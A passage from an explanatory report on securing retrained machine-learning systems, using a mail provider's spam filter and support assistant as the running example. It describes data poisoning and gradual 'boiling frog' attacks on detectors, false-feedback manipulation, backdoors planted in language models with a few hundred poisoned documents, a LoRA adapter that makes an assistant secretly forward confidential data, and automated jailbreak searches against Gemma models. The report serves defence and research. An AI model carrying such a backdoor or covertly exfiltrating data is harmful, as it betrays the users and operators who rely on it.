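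The recipient test needs repeating mainly when the tool changes, because hidden code works however the model responds to it. The description test depends on how the model responds to text, and a fine-tuned model may follow an instruction that its predecessor ignored. The provider should therefore add the description test to its regression suite, the stored set of tests that it runs on every new version. MITRE's AI Red Team mitigation, added in July 2026, advises organisations to turn confirmed failures into regression tests and detection logic where appropriate. Cunningham and Dotter describe scripted exercises in which testers can try prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot and choose which model to use. Testers could use the same script to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

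A detection rule looks for the same failure in live use. For every email the assistant sends, the provider compares the recipients in the assistant's request with those in the mail server's delivery log, and an alarm goes off if the log contains an address that the request did not. The rule needs both records and an identifier that links them. SANS, a security training organisation, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes (digital fingerprints of files). Those logs do not contain file hashes, so the search could never have found anything. The mail provider can avoid this mistake by modifying a test version of the tool to bcc one of the provider's own addresses, then checking that the alarm goes off.

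One named person should be responsible for the result. The support team runs the assistant and the mail team runs the servers, so each could otherwise assume that the other will deal with the alarm. If a supplier does some of the work, *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, from the Western Australian government's WA SOC, offers a possible standard: vendors should report their detection coverage monthly and incidents within 24 hours.

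The last item is a review date. For AML.T0110, a sensible choice is the next ATLAS release, fine-tuning or email tool update, whichever comes first. The July changes to the ATLAS entry would have triggered a review even if the provider had changed nothing.

### Choosing which attacks to test first

A small team can't do all this for every ATLAS technique at once. OWASP's ranking can help it set priorities, but the ranking is the same for every organisation. FRAME, a method by Shapira and colleagues, ranks attacks for a specific system and type of attacker, such as a customer, an employee or an outsider.

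Someone who knows the system fills in a questionnaire about how it works, what the attacker can do and how much different kinds of harm would matter. FRAME gives each condition that an attack needs a score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the scores together. An attack with many difficult conditions therefore gets a low feasibility score. FRAME takes the logarithm of that score and rescales it from 0 to 1 relative to the other attacks on the system. It then estimates the attack's success rate from published experiments, giving more weight to experiments on similar systems. For an attack carried out digitally, the calculation is:

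likelihood = rescaled feasibility × success rate

risk = 10 × likelihood × impact, up to a maximum of 10

Suppose an evasion attack on the spam filter has a rescaled feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.6 and an impact of 0.9. Its likelihood is then 0.48 and its risk score 4.32. The method also sets the score to zero when an attack is impossible, for example when it needs the filter's exact confidence score but the spammer can see only whether a message was delivered. Feasibility is relative to the other attacks on the same system, so a 4 for the spam filter may not represent the same danger as a 4 for the support assistant.

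Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including a malware classifier for email. For a model that ranks product reviews on a shopping site, the highest-scoring risks were two evasion attacks (5.984 and 5.593), followed by an attack to slow the system down (2.849). Privacy mattered more for the email classifier because its owners handled sensitive messages and had to comply with regulations.

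Three specialists in attacks on machine learning gave FRAME's rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. For individual attacks, they gave averages of 9.2 for the accuracy of the scores and 8.9 for relevance. The people who worked on the systems also agreed with the results. But the specialists saw FRAME's output before they rated it, and they discussed each case and completed the questionnaire together. A stronger test would have asked each of them to rank the attacks independently first. The study also did not compare the rankings with later attacks on the six systems. The success rates may contain errors too, because a language model extracted them from the papers. In a manual check of 50 records, the average accuracy score was 0.8 out of 1.

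FRAME can also recalculate risks after retraining. One example uses adversarial retraining, which adds attack examples to the training data. FRAME multiplies the old risk scores for evasion by 0.3, the attack's success rate after retraining. The highest evasion score falls from 5.984 to 1.795, and the attack that slows the system down becomes the top risk. This calculation probably overstates the improvement. The old score already includes the old success rate, so the new rate should replace it, not multiply it. If the old rate was 0.6, a new rate of 0.3 would halve the risk, whereas FRAME's formula cuts it by 70%.

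### Does using a catalogue make a system safer?

Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, recommends that teams consider ATLAS because, in its experience, those without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. AML.T0110 is one risk that a team might overlook. A support team that checks its assistant for rude or inaccurate replies has little reason to check its emails for blind-copy recipients until someone points out that email tools have added them.

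People can share a vocabulary and still use it differently. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, examines the detection rules in three commercial security products. The study looked at 37 threats, such as particular malware, that at least two sets of rules named explicitly. Suppliers often gave the same behaviour different but equally defensible ATT&CK labels. Two analysts using different products could therefore reach different conclusions about the same attack.

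The same study supports a common criticism of checklists, that ticking off a technique shows little about how well an organisation can detect it. The three products had rules for 48% to 55% of ATT&CK's techniques. When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules the suppliers had rated as low or medium risk, coverage fell to 25% or 26%. Full coverage would also be a poor target. None of the products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques, in some cases because a rule would produce too many false alarms or because the activity happened outside the systems the products monitor.

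MITRE has responded to this criticism by measuring the quality of detection as well as its breadth (Feffer, 2026, *Beyond the Heatmap*). An intruder can create a scheduled task on a Windows computer in several ways, such as running a command or editing the registry directly, and Feffer calls each way an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and an organisation's rules detect two, the organisation's implementation coverage for that technique is 2/8, though a simple chart might mark the technique as covered. Feffer also scores robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid the signal behind a rule, and precision, which is how well that signal separates attacks from normal activity.

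The mail provider's rule for blind copies has high precision if the email tool has no legitimate reason to add recipients. It is less robust, because an attacker who controls the tool's code could send the message to an outside server in a separate connection. Blocking the tool from connecting to anything except the mail server would prevent this. The rule also does not address malicious tool descriptions. Despite these gaps, the provider could still colour AML.T0110 green on a simple chart.

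MITRE built this scoring system for ATT&CK and for Windows logs, where defenders can list many of the ways to carry out a technique. Two Windows case studies, summarised in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts*, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in detection. An equivalent for ATLAS would be harder to build because prompt injection can use almost any wording. A list of known versions would never be complete, and retraining can change which of them work.

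Catalogues lag behind attackers because MITRE depends on someone noticing an attack and disclosing it, though monthly releases and rapid reports shorten the delay. The mail provider can put a threat report through the same steps as soon as the report appears, and add the ATLAS number later.

Rankings also have a weakness, since they can reflect what practitioners voted for or what victims happened to report. MITRE's maturity labels don't depend on a vote, but they don't show how common an attack is. FRAME adjusts its ranking to the system but relies on research dominated by computer vision. These methods are more useful for deciding what to test first than what to leave out. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine argues that a taxonomy is not enough by itself, and that teams must keep assessing risk for as long as an AI system is in use.

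None of this work shows that using a catalogue reduces successful attacks. Virkud and colleagues examined the rules in security products, Feffer's method scores detection signals, and Shapira and colleagues measured whether people agreed with a ranking. To measure the effect on attacks, researchers would need to compare similar organisations with and without a catalogue and count both attempted and successful attacks. Counting only reported incidents could be misleading, because an organisation that starts using a catalogue may notice attacks it previously missed and report more incidents even as fewer attacks succeed.

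## How can an attacker use the retraining itself?

Retraining uses recent data to build the next model, so anyone who can supply some of that data can influence the model without breaking into any system. At the mail provider, an attacker needs only an ordinary account to contribute messages, spam reports and support conversations.

Corrupting the training data can also be easier than attacking a finished model. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, who study detectors that monitor industrial machinery for tampering, point out that it is hard to do much physical damage while evading a neural network detector. An attacker who wants to cause more damage may therefore try to corrupt the detector's training data, then launch the main attack.

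### Shifting what counts as normal

Suppose the mail provider's alarm goes off whenever an account sends over 20% more messages than the week before. A spammer's account starts at 1,000 messages a day and grows by 10% a week. It never triggers the alarm, but after twelve weeks it is sending about 3,100 messages a day. A limit fixed at 20% above the original level would have caught it after two weeks, at 1,210 messages a day. The spammer succeeds because the provider resets the baseline every week with data that the spammer helped produce.

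In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested this idea, which they called a "Boiling Frog" attack, on a detector for internet backbone networks. The detector measures the traffic on every link in five-minute intervals and uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main patterns in which the measurements rise and fall together. It treats traffic that fits those patterns as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit. Each week the operator retrains it on the previous week's traffic, leaving out any intervals that the old detector flagged.

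The simulated attacker wants to flood a victim with traffic along one route through the network. Beforehand, the attacker sends junk traffic along the same route, adding the most when the route is already busy. PCA finds the directions in which the data varies most, so the junk traffic shifts the learned patterns towards that route, and the later flood looks like ordinary variation.

Rubinstein and colleagues first tried this within a single training week, using real traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 access points. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. When junk traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10%, it missed 28%. The attacker had to raise the load by about 18% to make the detector miss 50% of the floods in one week.

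In the gradual version, increasing the junk traffic by 5% a week brought the miss rate to 50% after three weeks, and increasing it by 15% a week brought the miss rate above 70%. Leaving the flagged intervals out of the retraining data did little to help. At weekly growth rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, the old detector rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15% it rejected much more at first, but after about a month the poisoned data had distorted the detector so much that its rejection rate fell to the same low level.

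The gradual attack saves less traffic than these figures suggest. Three increases of 5% compound to nearly 16%, close to the 18% needed in a single week. The attacker's main advantage is that no week looks very different from the one before.

The two experiments also used different data. Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the traffic for the gradual attack because the real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector often worked poorly even without an attacker. They argue that steady traffic is the easiest case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. However, steady traffic also helps an attacker who needs to plan several weeks ahead, so the 50% figure might not apply to a real network.

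More frequent retraining gives an attacker more updates through which to change the model. A weekly schedule produces 13 updates in three months, while Cursor's pace of one every five hours produces about 430. If a provider sets the same limit on how much each version can differ from the last, the faster schedule allows far more total change.

### How many poisoned points does it take?

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how fast an attacker can shift the region that a very simple detector accepts. The detector represents each event, such as a web request, as a point in space. It stores the mean of *n* past points and accepts a new point if it lies within distance *r* of that mean. The attacker wants to move this sphere until it covers a malicious request that starts outside it.

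The attacker's best move is to submit a point on the very edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious request. The detector accepts the point and updates its mean. If it always uses a fixed number of points, *n*, the update is:

new mean = old mean + (new point − old mean) / *n*

The new point is a distance *r* from the old mean, so the mean moves by *r*/*n*. The sphere moves with it, so the attacker can place the next point slightly further out. After *k* points, the mean has moved by *kr*/*n*.

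If the detector keeps all its data, each new point counts for less than the one before. The first moves the mean by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. The sum of these steps is approximately:

total shift = *r* × ln(1 + *k*/*n*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, the two formulas give:

| Shift the attacker wants | Points needed with a fixed window | Points needed if the detector keeps all data |
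|---|---|---|
| *r* | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2*r* | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 3*r* | 3,000 | about 19,100 |
| 5*r* | 5,000 | about 147,400 |

If the detector keeps all its data, an attacker needs a very large number of points to shift it far, but the detector also adapts slowly to legitimate changes, which are usually the reason for retraining it. A longer window is a compromise. If the window holds 10,000 points instead of 1,000, the attacker needs 30,000 points for a shift of 3*r*, but the detector also needs ten times as many legitimate points to adjust.

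These results depend on several assumptions:

- The attacker supplies every new point, so no honest data pulls the mean back.
- The attacker knows the current mean and the radius, and can add data but not change or delete what is already there.
- The detector updates after every point, and the radius stays the same.
- In the fixed-window case, the detector makes room for each new point by removing a point at the current mean. Real systems more often remove the oldest point.

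Changing the removal rule does not make the detector secure. Kloft and Laskov conclude that a detector that removes its oldest point is also insecure. The oldest points lie behind the moving mean, so removing them can push the mean further forward. They also tested a rule that preserves variety by removing the stored point nearest to the new one. In simulations, the attacker still made steady progress, and did so faster when the data had more dimensions.

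### Why the attacker's share of the data matters

The assumption that the attacker supplies all the new data makes the biggest difference. Suppose instead the provider recalculates the mean once a week from that week's data alone, and the attacker supplies 5% of it. The honest data stays centred on the original mean. In the first week, the attacker places points at a distance *r* from the original mean and moves the mean by 0.05*r*. In the second week, the attacker can place points at 1.05*r*, which puts the mean 0.0525*r* from its original position. In the third week it reaches about 0.0526*r*, and after that it hardly moves.

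Kloft and Laskov proved the same limit for a detector that updates after every point. If the attacker controls a share *v* of the data, the expected shift never exceeds:

*r* × *v* / (1 − *v*)

With 5% of the data, the attacker can achieve a shift of only about 5% of the radius *r*, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 3*r* would require 75% of the data. This helps explain why the network attack worked so well, because the attacker could send junk along the chosen route all week, affecting a large share of the measurements there.

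Kloft and Laskov then tested the theory on 2,950 real web requests and 20 types of attack on web servers. The attacks lay only 0.058 to 0.179 of a radius outside the sphere, so they needed much smaller shifts than those in the table. According to the formula, an attacker would need 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation of one attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

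Generating even 5% of the traffic could be expensive on a busy website, but it might cost very little on a quiet one or in a part of the data that few honest users contribute to. The mail provider should therefore measure traffic shares within each language, customer group and type of message, as well as across the whole service.

The limit also assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest data. As the sphere moves, some honest points fall outside it. If the detector rejects them, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises and the sphere moves faster. Kloft and Laskov propose that the detector stop learning and return to a safe version when its false alarm rate passes a threshold. In their tests, the detector normally raised false alarms on about 0.1% of honest requests, and they suggested pausing at 0.5%. With this rule, the limit for an attacker who controls 5% of the data rises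 from 5.3% to 5.8% of the radius.

To apply the rule, a provider can hold new data for a day or so and estimate the false-alarm rate before training on it. That estimate requires some data that the provider knows to be legitimate. An attacker could also cause false alarms to keep the detector from learning, and then use a new technique that the frozen version does not recognise. Whoever investigates a pause needs to consider this before leaving learning switched off for weeks.

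### Detectors that resist extreme data

Another defence is to use statistics that a few extreme values cannot distort. For example, the values 9, 10, 10, 11 and 100 have a mean of 28 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of about 40, although four of the five are close to 10. Their median is 10, and their median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the median, is 1. Changing the 100 to 1,000 would greatly increase the mean and standard deviation but leave both median-based measures unchanged.

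Rubinstein and colleagues built ANTIDOTE, a version of the network detector based on the median absolute deviation. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) reports that attacks within a single training week evaded ANTIDOTE about half as often as they evaded the original. ANTIDOTE was slightly worse than the original on clean data, but better once junk traffic raised the load by 5%. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had already found, in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, that a simpler change, giving the original detector more patterns to learn, did not protect it.

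Part of ANTIDOTE's advantage may come from the choice of attacks. The most effective attack on the original detector was the least effective on ANTIDOTE, but it had been designed for the original. An attack designed for ANTIDOTE might work better. A crude attack that added a fixed amount of junk at random times worked as well on ANTIDOTE as the sophisticated ones. It shifted roughly half of the data by that amount, which made it hard to tell the original pattern from the shifted one. Median-based methods are most useful when the attacker controls a small share of the data and has to use extreme values.

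To help catch slow changes, the provider can keep a fixed set of examples that staff have checked and that live data never enters. It can then compare each new model on that set with both the original model and the previous one. If the checks allow each release to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, twenty releases can lose ten points without failing a check, but a comparison with the original would reveal the loss.

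The trusted set becomes less useful as legitimate mail changes. A set from two years ago would contain none of today's delivery notices, so a good new filter might score badly on it. Staff have to add recent examples, and each addition could let in poisoned data. They can reduce this risk by checking additions by hand and keeping the older examples in a separate set.

The tools used to decide when to retrain also need protection. Many organisations retrain when a drift detector flags a change in incoming data, and these detectors are vulnerable to the attacks that Yang and colleagues studied. An attacker who could suppress drift alarms might delay a needed update, while one who could trigger them might get the provider to retrain just after poisoned data had arrived.

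### False feedback

Feedback lets an attacker control labels as well as content, as in the Gmail campaigns that Bursztein described. A small share of the feedback can determine how a spam filter classifies one message. Suppose the mail provider receives 200,000 reports a week, and 300 accounts controlled by a spammer mark one advertisement as "not spam". Those reports are only 0.15% of the total, but if 60 honest users report the same advertisement as spam, 83% of its labels are false. Counting reports for each group of similar messages would reveal this attack, which an overall limit on suspicious feedback would miss.

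The usual defence is to limit how much any one source can contribute. The provider might count only one report per account for each group of messages, and give new accounts less weight than old ones. The first rule does not stop an attacker who submits one report from each of 300 accounts. The second delays the attacker, who must either wait for the accounts to age or buy old ones, but it also gives less weight to honest reports from new customers. Grouping accounts that share a payment card, device or network address can reduce the 300 accounts to fewer sources, although it can also treat employees who share an office connection as one source.

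Staff can check some labels themselves, but a random sample is unlikely to find a small campaign. If spammers send 500 messages among ten million and staff check 2,000 at random, there is only about a 10% chance that the sample includes any of the spammers' messages. Checking messages where user reports disagree with the current filter would be more efficient, because an attacker who wants to change the filter's decisions has to submit labels that contradict them.

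Language models can learn from false feedback too. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) discusses earlier work that planted a backdoor by poisoning those preferences. If the mail provider used thumbs-up ratings to fine-tune its support assistant, a group of customers could upvote answers that promise refunds outside the policy.

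*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists manipulation of feedback interfaces and tampering with telemetry, the usage records that a system collects automatically, among the threats to deployed language models. A provider that removes explicit ratings but trains on signs of satisfaction, such as short conversations or customers who don't return, still uses data that customers can influence. The paper is an argument for monitoring and does not measure how often these attacks happen.

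Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in March 2016, within a day of its launch, after users got it to post offensive messages. Some of those messages came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning, so the incident is weak evidence of how quickly feedback can change a model's parameters.

### Testing a batch before training on it

Before adding a batch of data, a provider can train one model with it and one without it, then compare them on trusted examples. If the model trained with the batch makes more mistakes, the provider rejects the batch. Nelson's dissertation includes such a defence for spam filters, called Reject On Negative Impact.

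This works best against poisoning that does broad damage, such as the SpamBayes attack described earlier, because the damage would show up on almost any set of normal messages. Nelson also found real emails that resembled this attack. They contained many rare words but no advertisement, and training on them would probably have taught a filter to associate those words with spam. Nobody knows whether the senders intended this, but a trial would measure the batch's effect regardless.

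Targeted poisoning is harder to catch. If an attacker wants to block one competitor's bid, the trusted examples would have to include something very similar to that bid to reveal the attack. Gradual poisoning can also go undetected, because each batch does too little damage to stand out from normal variation between training runs. The provider can test several weeks' data together as well as each week's separately, so that small effects may add up enough to detect.

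A spam filter may train in minutes, so the provider can test many batches. Fine-tuning a large language model twice for every batch would take much more compute, so the provider could reserve the test for data sources that are new or have suddenly grown. Alternatively, it could use a smaller model as a rough substitute, though that model may not respond to the poisoned data in the same way.

### Planting a backdoor in a language model

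Measuring average accuracy or testing on ordinary examples is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data. This would make larger models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model received an amount of text suited to its size, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed in. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared.

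One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to install a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. The backdoor was about equally strong across sizes, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to the mail provider. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, while the number of poisoned examples mattered much more. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model still refused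 harmful requests and performed about as well on standard tests as a model trained without the poisoned data.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data protects Kloft and Laskov's detector because the detector relies on an average, so adding honest data weakens the attack. Honest data gave little protection against the backdoors, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A rule that no source may supply more than 1% of the training set would allow 100 examples in a set of 10,000 but 1,000 in a set of 100,000. For fine-tuning data, the provider should therefore also limit the number of examples per source, and should not raise that limit automatically as the dataset grows.

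The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour, and a different behaviour could need fewer or more examples, so it is not a general safety threshold. The study also did not establish whether backdoors planted in early training survive the later training that turns a language model into a safe assistant. Earlier research on that question is inconclusive.

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. A provider therefore can't assume that one quarter's clean fine-tuning will remove a backdoor from the previous quarter's data. Retraining from the supplier's original model would remove a backdoor that came from the provider's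 own data, as long as the provider also removed the poisoned examples.

Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behaviour that was planted in the base model. Researchers have built language models that behave normally in initial tests but show planted behaviour after further training, much like models that look harmless until someone compresses them. A provider that tests only the supplier's original model could miss this behaviour, so it needs to repeat the tests after fine-tuning. It should also record which base model it used, because cleaning its own data would not remove a backdoor that came from the supplier.

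Data provenance, the record of where data came from, makes these defences practical. For each training example, the provider can store the source, the account, the collection date and any later changes. If it discovers that an account is malicious, it can find every model trained on that account's data and retrain those models without it. However, provenance records do not show whether an example is harmless. A genuine customer can submit poisoned text, and so can a contractor hired to write training examples. Souly and colleagues mention contractors as a possible route, but note that researchers have studied it less than poisoning through the public web.

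### Replacing the model instead of its data

An attacker who gains access to the provider's systems can compromise a model without influencing its training. Most organisations store approved models in a registry, and their servers download new versions from it. Someone who can write to the registry can wait until a clean model passes its tests and then replace it with a poisoned one. Checks on the training data would not detect the replacement.

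MITRE lists model registries, training pipelines, notebooks and experiment trackers among the systems that intruders may try to reach once inside a network. Zhang and colleagues separately list compromise of the update system, the registry and the model's runtime environment. A regular release schedule helps the intruder because staff expect a new model file every week.

The file an attacker changes can be small. Many organisations customise a language model with an adapter, a separate set of parameters that modifies the original model while it runs. In *LoRA backdoor threat*, published in September 2026, the software company Red Hat reproduced an attack in which a 35-megabyte adapter made an assistant secretly forward confidential research data. The assistant did this on both test prompts that contained such data and behaved normally on the two that did not. The original model behaved normally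 on all four. The demonstration used invented data and a very small model, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Red Hat recommends treating adapters as carefully as executable software. The organisation should keep them in a private registry and identify each one by its digest, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The digest changes if the file changes, so it is more reliable than a name such as "latest", which can later point to a different file. The organisation should also sign each adapter and record who trained it, on which base model and with what data. Red Hat sells products for this, but a provider can apply the same measures with other tools.

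A digest shows that the file has not changed since approval, and a signature shows that someone with the right key approved it, but neither shows that the model is safe. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the provider will put a valid signature on a poisoned model. An intruder who steals the signing key can also approve a replacement model. Separating the people and systems that train models from those that sign them makes this harder, because the intruder then has to compromise both.

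Checks on the registry also miss changes to a running model. Some serving software can load an adapter without a restart, and Red Hat warns against enabling this feature in production. An attacker who gains access to this feature could add an adapter, use it and remove it, leaving the approved files untouched. The provider should disable the feature where it can, restrict who can reach the serving system, and regularly compare the models and adapters in memory with the approved list. A daily comparison could miss an adapter loaded for ten minutes, so the provider also needs a log of every load and removal, stored where someone who controls the model server cannot erase it.

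## Does a retrained model keep the old one's resistance to attack?

Retraining can weaken a model even if nobody has tampered with the data. Training is designed to reduce average error, so a retrained spam filter may block more attacks than the old one but still let through some that the old one blocked.

### Counting what an update breaks

A negative flip is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, give the rate for a test set of *m* inputs as:

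negative flip rate = (1/*m*) × Σ [old(*x*) = *y* and new(*x*) ≠ *y*]

Here *x* is an input, *y* is its correct label, and old(*x*) and new(*x*) are the two models' answers. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of inputs that the update broke.

A robustness negative flip is a case where testers found no working attack against the old model but find one against the new model:

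robustness negative flip rate = (1/*m*) × Σ [old(*x*′) = *y* and new(*x*″) ≠ *y*]

In this formula, *x*′ and *x*″ are the most damaging altered versions of *x* that testers can find against the old model and the new model, respectively. Both must stay within a fixed limit on how much an attacker may change *x*. For a spam filter, the limit might be the number of words a spammer can add before the advertisement becomes unreadable.

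The old model counts as resistant only if every permitted alteration fails, but one successful alteration is enough to show that the new model is vulnerable. Testers can't try every alteration, so "resistant" means that a thorough search found nothing. They should search equally hard against both models, because a hasty search against the old model would make it look more resistant than it was and produce some false flips.

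Suppose the mail provider's security team takes 1,000 spam messages. For each one, it searches for a disguised version that gets past the old filter, then searches again for one that gets past the new filter.

| | New filter resists | New filter fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter resists | 875 | 25 | 900 |
| Old filter fails | 55 | 45 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The new filter stops 55 attacks that used to succeed but lets through 25 that used to fail, so the attack success rate falls from 10% to 7%. Reporting only these two rates would show a clear improvement but hide the 25 newly successful attacks. The rates would be the same if the update had stopped 30 attacks and let through no new ones, or stopped 100 and let through 70 new ones.

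The robustness negative flip rate is 25/1,000, or 2.5%. These 25 attacks make up more than a third of the 70 that still work. Each is only 0.1% of the test, but a spammer who finds one can send it to a million customers.

### Why testers have to search again

The team could save time by storing the attacks it found against the old filter and replaying them against the new one. This would show whether those attacks still work, but it would miss many of the new filter's own weaknesses, because the team found the attacks by searching for mistakes in the old filter.

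In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of openly available language models, against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. An automated search repeatedly altered the jailbreaks and kept the most successful ones. Mitra ran the search three times against each generation and then replayed the resulting attacks on the other three generations.

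Attacks developed against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 but only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. New attacks developed against Gemma 4 succeeded 12.3% of the time, so a tester who only replayed the Gemma 3 attacks would have underestimated Gemma 4's weakness by a factor of five. Across all pairs of generations, replayed attacks succeeded 1.4% to 7.9% of the time, while new ones succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time.

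### Flips in image classifiers

Angioni and colleagues looked for robustness negative flips in seven image classifiers whose developers had trained them to resist attack. They treated every possible pair of classifiers as an old model and its replacement, and tested them on 2,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes. The attacker could change each colour value in a picture by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, which is hard for a person to see.

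Even when the replacement model was more robust on average, roughly 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips, meaning they withstood attack on the old model but not on the new one. In one update, the attack success rate fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a net gain of 18 images, as 144 images became resistant and 126 became vulnerable. Ordinary accuracy also improved in this update, though 3.34% of images were negative flips, which the old model classified correctly and the new one did not.

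These classifiers had different designs and training methods, so replacing one with another is a bigger change than retraining the same spam filter on another week's mail. Angioni and colleagues expect similar flips in spam and malware detection but tested only images. The range of 2% to 6% is therefore good evidence that the problem exists, but it can't be used to predict the mail provider's rate.

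### Training a new model to keep the old one's strengths

Angioni and colleagues also proposed a remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training. Like the adversarial retraining described earlier, it trains the model on attack examples, but it also penalises the new model for departing from the old one's answers on examples where the old one withstood the attack. It works as follows:

1. Start with a copy of the replacement model, which is already more accurate and robust on average than the old one.
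2. For each training image, search for a permitted alteration that gives the copy a high penalty under the formula below.
3. Adjust the copy's parameters to reduce the penalty on that altered image.
4. Repeat this for the whole training set. Angioni and colleagues made twelve passes.

The penalty has three parts:

penalty = *γ* × classification error + *α* × distance from the replacement model's outputs + *β* × distance from the old model's outputs

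The last part applies only if the old model classifies the altered image correctly. The weights *γ*, *α* and *β* add up to 1, so more emphasis on the old model's strengths leaves less for the other two aims.

The benefit was small. Angioni and colleagues tried the method on ten updates with high rates of robustness negative flips and compared the results with simply installing the replacement. The rate fell in seven updates and rose in three, with an average drop of 0.18 percentage points, or fewer than four images in 2,000. Ordinary errors fell by 1.62 points and ordinary negative flips by 1 point, but the attack success rate rose by 0.29 points. The method also requires the developer to keep the old model, generate new attacks throughout training and find suitable weights.

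An earlier method, positive-congruent training, shows that protecting accuracy alone can leave a model easier to attack. It trains the new model to match the old one's outputs on unaltered images that the old one classified correctly. In the same ten updates, it reduced ordinary negative flips by an average of 1.58 points but increased robustness negative flips by 11.05 points. In one update, the attack success rate rose from 40.65% to 84.05% even though ordinary accuracy improved.

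Newer methods can reduce ordinary flips further. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) studies updates that add new classes, as the mail provider might do by separating phishing from other spam. Extra classes leave less room between the existing ones, so a small shift in a boundary can change an answer. The paper's method widens the margins around the old classes, and it cut the negative flip rate from 14.0% to 9.3% on one image collection and from 9.2% to 6.0% on another. Those figures are for ordinary images, so a provider that adopted the method would still need to test the retrained model against attacks.

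### A security model that became easier to fool

Fine-tuning a language model for security work can have a similar effect. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which had extra training on cybersecurity text, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta with the same architecture. Both had to decide whether scripts in PowerShell, a language for controlling Windows computers, were malicious.

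Foundation-Sec correctly classified all the scripts in 74 matched pairs of malicious and harmless scripts, and Llama classified 95.3% of them correctly. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts so that they looked different but did the same thing. Foundation-Sec missed 6 of 44 rewritten scripts in the first set, 4 of 46 in the second and 9 of 63 in the third. Llama missed none of the 153.

Only a few kinds of rewriting caused Foundation-Sec to miss scripts. Fetterman tried several of those kinds on only four scripts, so the totals do not measure how often real attackers would succeed. However, the results show that a model can score perfectly on ordinary examples and still have weaknesses that a similar model lacks.

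There are two reasons for caution in blaming the cybersecurity training:

- Llama's extra errors on the ordinary scripts were mainly false alarms. It was also more confident on average that malicious scripts were malicious, so some of its resistance may come from a greater readiness to call any script malicious.
- Foundation-Sec did not start from the Llama model in the comparison. Its developers continued training Meta's underlying base model on cybersecurity text and then taught it to follow instructions, which Meta had done separately for its own version. Differences in that last stage may also matter.

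Fetterman examined the models' internal calculations to see what had gone wrong. In the missed cases studied most closely, Foundation-Sec still detected evidence that the script was malicious, but later calculations reversed the effect of that evidence. This suggested that, before creating any disguised scripts, testers can blank out the telltale commands in ordinary malicious scripts and check whether each model becomes more or less confident that the scripts are malicious.

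For one family of commands, Llama became less confident, as expected, while Foundation-Sec became more confident. Foundation-Sec later missed all four scripts in which Fetterman disguised these commands in one particular way. However, the check flagged only that family, and Foundation-Sec also missed disguised commands from other families, so the check is more useful for deciding where to start testing than for ruling out weaknesses.

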